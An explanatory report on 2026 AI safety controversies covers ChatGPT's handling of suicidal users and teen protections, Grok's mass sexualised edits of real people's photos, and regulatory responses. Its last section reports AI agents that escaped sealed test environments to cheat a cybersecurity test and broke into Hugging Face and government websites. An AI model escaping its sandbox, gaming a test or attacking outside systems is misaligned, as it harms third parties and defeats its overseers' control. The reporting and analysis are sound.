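On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. By this account, the fault lies in the product, and a person in distress can run into it without trying to get around its safeguards.

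OpenAI kept the older description in court. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, it blamed the harm partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that he had used it in ways the company's terms forbade. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Defence lawyers have to raise the arguments available to them, but this last one weakens the charge of misuse, because a chatbot that suggests help a hundred times and carries on talking is failing in much the way OpenAI had described in August.

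In his September post, Altman shifted the focus to age, writing, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens." Teenagers would get a version of ChatGPT that refused to flirt or to discuss suicide, even for a short story, while adults could have both the flirtation and the story. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further work on OpenAI's earlier concern, risks that emerge gradually. But OpenAI's main new product was ChatGPT for Teens, a set of rules for one age group.

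Protections based on age do little for adults, and three of the four people whose deaths led to the November 2025 suits were over 18. For adults, OpenAI has relied on improving the model itself and on a "trusted contact" feature. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the feature, which lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to notify.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, contains the company's first estimate of how many users talk about suicide. In a given week, 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so:

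$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000$ people a week

This figure is rough because something so rare is hard to count. If OpenAI's detector caught 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 800,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change materially.

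The announcement also reported how much a 3 October update had improved ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to good and bad answers, then measured how often the model's answers failed to meet the guides' standards.

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall on hard cases, graded by clinicians | Automated test: replies that met the guides |
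|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the figures for real use are relative to the friendlier version of GPT-5 from 15 August. The gains in real use may therefore partly reverse a decline in that version, rather than improve on the original GPT-5.

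Even if every number in the table is right, it can't settle whether fewer people came to harm. Put simply, the number of people harmed is

$H = N \times b \times h$

where $N$ is the number of vulnerable conversations, $b$ is the share in which the chatbot replies badly and $h$ is the chance that a bad reply leads to harm. OpenAI reported a fall in $b$. It did not measure $h$, and the bad replies that remained could have been the most dangerous ones. Nor did it publish $b$ itself for real use, and a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent looks the same as one from 1 to 0.35. Conversations that its detector missed don't appear in $b$ at all.

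OpenAI also wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and then graded it against them, which raises the same doubt as its sycophancy scores. The clinicians were a partial check, but they belonged to OpenAI's network. They agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

To learn whether harm fell, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards, perhaps by following volunteers who used different versions. Without that kind of evidence, it is also hard to say how much harm ChatGPT causes. Many of the 1.2 million people were presumably in distress before they opened it, and some may have got help because of what it told them. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on the lawsuits, since the first filings often leave out much of a complicated life. That is fair, and the missing details matter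 a great deal for deciding who should pay damages. They matter less for deciding what to fix, because OpenAI can tell that a reply breaks its own rules without knowing whether it caused a death.

### The same questions before and after

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, has tested chatbots more often than most outsiders. In April 2025, with Stanford researchers, it judged Character.AI and two other companion apps unsafe for anyone under 18. That October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, though it found that the safeguards had improved. A month later, the group's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI "Unacceptable" for that purpose. All four handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still missed other signs of mental illness.

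Those tests differed too much to show a trend, as the organisation says. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in early October 2026, makes a more useful before-and-after comparison. Testers put a large set of questions to ChatGPT between 13 July and 17 August, just before OpenAI launched the teen version. They asked the same questions again on the same kinds of account between 25 August and 28 September.

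Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 questions about mental health called for a referral to some source of help. These are the results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
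| gave any crisis line, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is about six replies, which could easily be chance. Mentions of crisis lines fell by about 20 replies, which is harder to attribute to chance. That fall came mostly from questions about depression, other mood problems, mania and psychosis. On suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a crisis line fell from 88 to 77 per cent, but the share that offered some resource stayed at 88 per cent. On substance use, the share that named a crisis line rose from 4 to 58 per cent.

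Before the launch, nearly every reply in the set contained a follow-up question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. OpenAI may have wanted the chatbot to seem less eager to prolong a conversation, but the missing questions were ones a doctor would have asked, and the replies still often ended with an offer to keep talking.

The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the content was sound and some of it better than before. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, restrictive eating or sexual role-play. Common Sense Media still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", largely because the chatbot did not reliably connect users in crisis with help. The organisation requires a 95 per cent success rate for the most severe dangers, and ChatGPT missed that on three of five. ChatGPT had also missed the standard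 on crisis referral before the teen version launched, so the rating doesn't mean the new version made everything worse.

The comparison also does not show that the teen settings caused the decline. The organisation acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the study had no matching set of adult accounts to reveal such a change. The organisation also did not calculate how often its graders agreed. Like OpenAI's own study, this one graded replies and did not follow real teenagers.

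Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on parental controls, and its head of AI programmes called them "a good starting point" in the launch announcement. In January 2026 the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children and AI. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* adds that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, partly funds the institute that ran the tests. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the conclusions. The harsh verdict is some evidence that the funding did not soften it.

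### The dispute over parental alerts

Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to receive an alert if the child seems to be at serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. A longer round of testing, which lasted weeks, produced four. Of the two alerts from before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two from after the launch arrived within an hour.

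Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on what an account has said over weeks, not on how alarming a single conversation is. OpenAI gave a different explanation after the tests, telling the organisation that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It then added this requirement to its help page. The company told Marketplace, for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active. It also blamed technical errors, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026).

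A waiting period would explain the results just as well, since the accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for weeks. But according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), only some of the new accounts fell within the three-hour period. Common Sense Media has not said how many fell outside it, which would do much to settle the dispute. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched. A parent could not have known about the delay either. OpenAI's objection applies only to the alerts, not to the results on crisis referrals.

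Human review makes it harder to alert parents quickly. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees check every flagged conversation before anyone contacts a parent, and that they aim to do so within an hour. If about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, and they show explicit signs of suicidal intent as often as other users, around 150,000 of them show such signs each week. Only those with linked accounts could trigger an alert, but a low threshold could still overwhelm a small team or send parents many false alarms.

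Alerting parents can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers in the test lived with an abusive father, yet the study counts the missing alert in her case as a failure. OpenAI has promised to share only what a parent needs to know to protect the child, but that helps less when the parent is abusive. Teenagers who expect their parents to get an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot, or use an account their parents don't know about.

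### Written rules and actual replies

OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the product would not "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". It had written this into its Model Spec for users under 18. Common Sense Media asked ChatGPT 168 questions about friendship, growing up and similar subjects before and after the change. Most replies were functionally identical, and some were nearly word for word. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, its answer in both periods included "You don't have to stop talking to me."

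The written rule had little visible effect on the product, at least in the first six weeks. The launch's schoolwork features had a similar weakness. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework with its tutoring mode switched off, it usually reminded them of the mode, but it did the homework in all 80 attempts.

The break reminders may soon become a legal issue. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long single chats, and none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. OpenAI says that fewer than 2 per cent of teen users spend more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, but that could still be a million teens or more. Whether California's three-hour rule covers these teens depends partly on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

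### Who counts as a teenager

All these protections depend on OpenAI knowing a user's age. The system it introduced in January 2026 estimates age from signals such as when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI had promised to treat users as minors whenever it was unsure of their age.

Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's age detection with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. For a week, testers wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may have been too short, because the system looks for patterns. Still, The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. At that rate,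 it would misclassify 12 million out of 100 million underage users. OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

Making the system stricter would identify more teenagers but also misclassify more adults as minors. If minors make up 100 million of 800 million users, each additional 1 per cent of adults misclassified is 7 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and resented having to prove their age with an official document or a video of their face. Many had already objected in September 2025, when OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a more cautious model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Their slogan, as quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, was close to the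 phrase Altman says OpenAI uses internally.

Altman conceded that asking for identification compromised adults' privacy but thought it worthwhile. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside firm, Persona, checks the document or selfie and deletes it within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users still have to trust a second company with their document or selfie.

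Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI had argued against exclusion in July, and its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares exclusion to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. A practical objection is that teenagers who lied about their age would end up in the adult version, with fewer protections than they have now. Common Sense Media's answer is to treat everyone as underage until they verify that they are adults. This would solve that problem, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age.

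## Sexualised images of real people: Grok and the regulators

Character.AI and OpenAI each announced new protections on the day a family sued them, but Elon Musk's company xAI took longer to accept that its own product was the problem. Its chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women and children with instructions for Grok to remove their clothes, and Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly. X at first threatened to punish the users, but within two weeks several governments had threatened to penalise the company and it had restricted Grok.

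### Counting the images

xAI had some warning. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in public, an article that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, lists among its references. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* adds that a button for editing any picture on X appeared just before Christmas.

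Use of Grok to make images soared on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

Several groups tried to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a collection of them for the nonprofit AI Forensics. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center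 for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with the help of AI.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | One day's posts | Early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
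| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised anyone, or 3 million over eleven days |

Oh's hourly rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, not far from the *Times*'s average of 200,000, although the two counts used different methods. CCDH's total is an extrapolation from its sample:

$\text{total} = \dfrac{\text{sexualised images in the sample}}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million}$

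According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images. CCDH judged that 101 of the images in the sample probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000 across X. Sampling error barely affects the estimate of three million sexualised images, but it matters more for the estimate for children, which is based on only 101 cases and could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in judging age would add to that uncertainty.

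The definitions make a bigger difference. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, included men, and did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some people had, including Musk. The 1.8 million figure is more cautious, but nobody knows how many of those images were made without consent. Even if only 3% were, that would be 54,000 images, compared with the 43,000 videos that one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted at its peak in 2023.

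The victims included musicians, actresses and ordinary users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Indicator describes an edit that put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse images, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children.

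### From blaming users to restricting Grok

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The post admitted a failure, but the chatbot writes posts on that account, so it's unclear whether anyone at xAI had approved the words. X's spokesperson instead told reporters that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which implied that the users were at fault and the tool needed no changes.

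The table sets the company's steps beside the pressure on it at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 January | Women ask for their pictures to be deleted; several governments object | Grok's account promises fixes; X threatens users |
| 8 or 9 January | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation; the EU orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Limits image generation on X to paying users |
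| 14 January | Indonesia blocks Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation on 12 January | Stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes; blocks such edits in countries where they are illegal |
| By October | Ofcom gathers evidence and presses for more | Blocks pornography for British users of Grok's app and website; tightens age checks on X |

In stakeholder theory's terms, the women had legitimate and urgent complaints but little power. One of them wrote on 5 January, "Immediately delete this." The governments did have power. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block British access to a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). India had ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). In California, Bonta opened an inquiry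 on the day X announced its ban on revealing edits.

These threats very probably caused the restrictions. X's head of product had just announced the highest engagement in the company's history, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to discourage people from using Grok. The blocks by country are especially strong evidence, because a company that had decided for itself that the pictures were harmful would be unlikely to have protected people only where the law required it. The complaints mattered too, because regulators would have had little reason to act so fast without them and the press coverage.

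X changed its description of the problem less than it changed the product. On 14 January it declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, which was broader than its earlier warning about illegal content. The new limits also applied to the tool, not only to its users. But X wrote that it would "continue" to have zero tolerance, implying that nothing had gone wrong. Meanwhile, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, Musk posted that the British government wanted any excuse for censorship.

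### Testing each fix

The restriction to paying users greatly reduced the number of images but did not stop Grok from undressing people. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still make such images and that Grok's website still produced them for free. In the sample described in AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. AI Forensics accused X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

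AI Forensics also re-examined the images Grok's account was posting and found that, by 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 per cent. Such before-and-after measurement by an outsider is rare in disputes with AI companies. Most of the fall came before X announced its ban on 14 January. X may have installed filters without announcing them, or paying users may have asked for different pictures.

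The improvement was also largely confined to X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people could get far more explicit images from Grok's website and app. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) reports that AI Forensics then analysed about 2,000 conversations and image requests from 19 January. An "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity, sexual activity or minimal attire. The sample may not be typical of Grok's users, but it shows that the restrictions had large gaps.

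Even on X, the filter was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January, and that some images from deleted posts could still be opened through direct links.

CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of people from Grok even when they told it that the people had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes further examples, including a video of Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

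xAI, now called SpaceXAI, did eventually restrict the app and website. Ofcom wrote in October that, around the time it opened its investigation, the company had blocked people from using them to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. This is hard to square with the tests from later in January, unless the blocks came after those tests or didn't work well. Ofcom is monitoring the restrictions but did not publish any test results of its own.

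### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding by mid-October, nine months after it opened its case "as a matter of the highest priority". It had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports, and was deciding whether X had broken the law. In the process, it found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed the fault. If Ofcom provisionally concludes that X broke the law, X can respond before the final decision.

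Ofcom could not investigate how Grok's app and website create illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. SpaceXAI still restricted both after Ofcom approached it. It later blocked pornographic images on the app and website for people with British internet addresses, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Regulators can evidently get a company to restrict a product without clear legal power over it, perhaps because they have that power over another part of the company's business.

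The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Before the investigation began, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The case was still undecided in early December.

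According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the Commission could object that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, and that one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If that is right, xAI barely treated the danger as a safety problem before the scandal, whatever its policies stated.

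Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law in this case, it has little hope of doing so with more contested material such as disinformation. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government to enforce the act less strictly. Vergnolle treats all of the estimated 23,000 images of children in CCDH's count as child sexual abuse material. Ofcom writes more carefully that such images "may amount to" it, and since CCDH's count included images of swimwear, some may fall outside the legal definition.

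French officials widened an existing investigation of X to include the deepfakes. Vergnolle links to a March *Le Monde* report that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. She also cites American lawsuits that allege xAI left out standard safeguards and trained Grok on child abuse images. It is unclear how far California's inquiry has progressed.

### Censorship and consent

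Musk's side has a better argument than the one he posted. People have always been able to draw rude pictures of politicians, and image-editing software lets anyone make convincing ones. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear, which is legal to publish in most countries. Blocking all such edits also stops harmless ones, such as a joke picture of oneself, whereas punishing people who break the law leaves everyone else free to make them.

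Ofcom replies that it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts to remove. It judges whether a company has taken suitable steps against content that is already illegal. This answers part of the objection, but a company that fears a large fine may well remove lawful pictures to be safe.

A stronger answer is that the women did not consent to strangers using Grok to undress them in photographs. Women who expect this may stop posting photographs, which limits their expression too. Punishing individual users works poorly when Grok produces thousands of these images an hour, because each victim first has to find the image and report it. X also published the images from Grok's own account, which makers of ordinary editing software don't do.

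But consent is difficult to build into a filter, since an image model has no way to check whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit. X solved this by refusing revealing edits of any real person. The rule also blocks some lawful jokes, which is a small loss for the protection it gives, but the loss would grow if companies applied the same caution to political satire.

### The EU bans the tools

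AI programs that undress people, known as "nudifiers", had caused scandals for years before Grok. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) recounts that members of the European Parliament wanted to ban them, and that Grok attracted more public attention than any of the small nudifier websites had. In July 2026 the EU added a ban to its AI Act in a wider revision that also delayed some of the act's other rules. The ban took effect on 2 December.

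The ban covers systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit acts, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three things it prohibits:

1. putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images;
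2. putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them;
3. using a system to make them.

The second prohibition matters most for Grok, ChatGPT and other general-purpose products, because it makes developers responsible for foreseeable misuse. X's first response, that offenders would suffer the consequences, would no longer be enough. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

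It isn't obvious, however, that the ban would have covered most of Grok's pictures. A picture of a woman standing in a bikini does not show her intimate parts, in the ordinary sense, or a sexual act. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Openly available image models pose another problem because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the new rules, someone who removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system. This is fairer to the developers, but regulators then have to find people who may be anonymous.

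Small nudifier sites may be just as hard for regulators to reach. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

This harm would exist without Grok. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That figure includes women whose names only appeared beside links to a nudifier. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online. They note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while new American and British rules allow 48 hours.

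There is little sign so far that the scandal led other companies to change their rules. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, though Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. IBTimes UK reports mixed results with Google's Gemini. Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025, seven months before the flood of images on X. The European ban gives every developer that sells in Europe a legal reason to strengthen its safeguards, which will make it harder to tell whether the scandal contributed to any later changes.

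## Calls to slow down: the agent incidents of 2026 and what followed

The failures that most alarmed AI developers in 2026 happened while the companies were training and testing their own models. Unlike Grok's changes to people's photographs, which anyone on X could see, these failures happened out of public view. They involved *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to work through a long task by themselves, instead of answering one question at a time.

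In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, and had got into outside organisations' systems. In September, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by the end of that month. It is unclear how many were serious.

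Developers could not blame users for these incidents, as they had for earlier harms. OpenAI had blamed the harm to Adam Raine partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and X had blamed the people who gave Grok its instructions, but no customer had told these agents to attack anyone. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account from late August, in which the company called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and conceded that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

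### A letter from staff and their bosses

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Their number later passed 1,300, and Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. Google's staff had appealed in 2018 to managers who disagreed with them, whereas this appeal was addressed to the US government and some managers signed it.

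The signatories asked it to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI models to do the research that produces better models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the letter as a request to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary.

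The signatories' main reason for not slowing down on their own was competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains using game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Either one would lose customers and investors to the other if it slowed alone, and could gain by racing if its rival slowed. So each company races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get a result that neither wanted. A law that binds both would solve the problem, and so might an agreement if each could check that the other was keeping to it. But companies train their models in private, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check training from outside.

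The comparison is favorable to the companies because it assumes all of them would prefer a joint slowdown, though a company that expects to win the race may not.

The break-in at Hugging Face probably strengthened an existing worry. The statement had more than a thousand signatures, which take time to collect, and it was about automated research, not security during tests. That summer the US government had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggests these restrictions may explain the statement's careful and slightly vague wording.

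### Pauses and a resignation

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 25 September the company said that training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models "remain paused", after an agent in training had reached a public chatbot that should have been out of bounds.

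The incidents very probably forced these pauses. No court or law required them, but the companies had to repair their test environments before they could trust the results. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk would have good reason to stop agents that break into other people's computers. Two of the leading developers paused for weeks after the 2026 incidents, whereas none had paused when campaigners asked them to in 2023.

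Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies on X of acting irresponsibly. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligent AI that improves itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 had refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticize the company, advised him before he left.

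Four days later, Amodei publicly called for slower progress. The resignation may have affected when he spoke, but he had already signed the July statement, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation, that the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Neither company agreed to the pause in development that Coxon wanted.

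### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress accelerate. The second was that the agents at Hugging Face had gone well beyond their task, and more capable agents might do the same with worse results. He warned that within six to twelve months, such agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two.

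He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each developer gives a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
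3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first of the three steps, which is the easiest because an evaluator can watch a company train a model without slowing the training down. The essay was consistent with Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, since both rest on the view that a careful developer shouldn't stop alone.

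Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Hassabis and Musk also responded favourably. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse of a released model but not from agents that escape during testing, which was half of Amodei's argument. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought there was too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose their own pace.

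Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the people making the proposal more than to its aim. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, made a similar complaint about countries, comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

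President Trump rejected the premise. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" designed to help China. His adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This opposition hurt Amodei's second step most, because that step needed the government to let competitors discuss limits.

### Subscribers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four developers in a federal court in California. They alleged that the executives' public agreement of 12 September was an illegal pact that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cited the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination.

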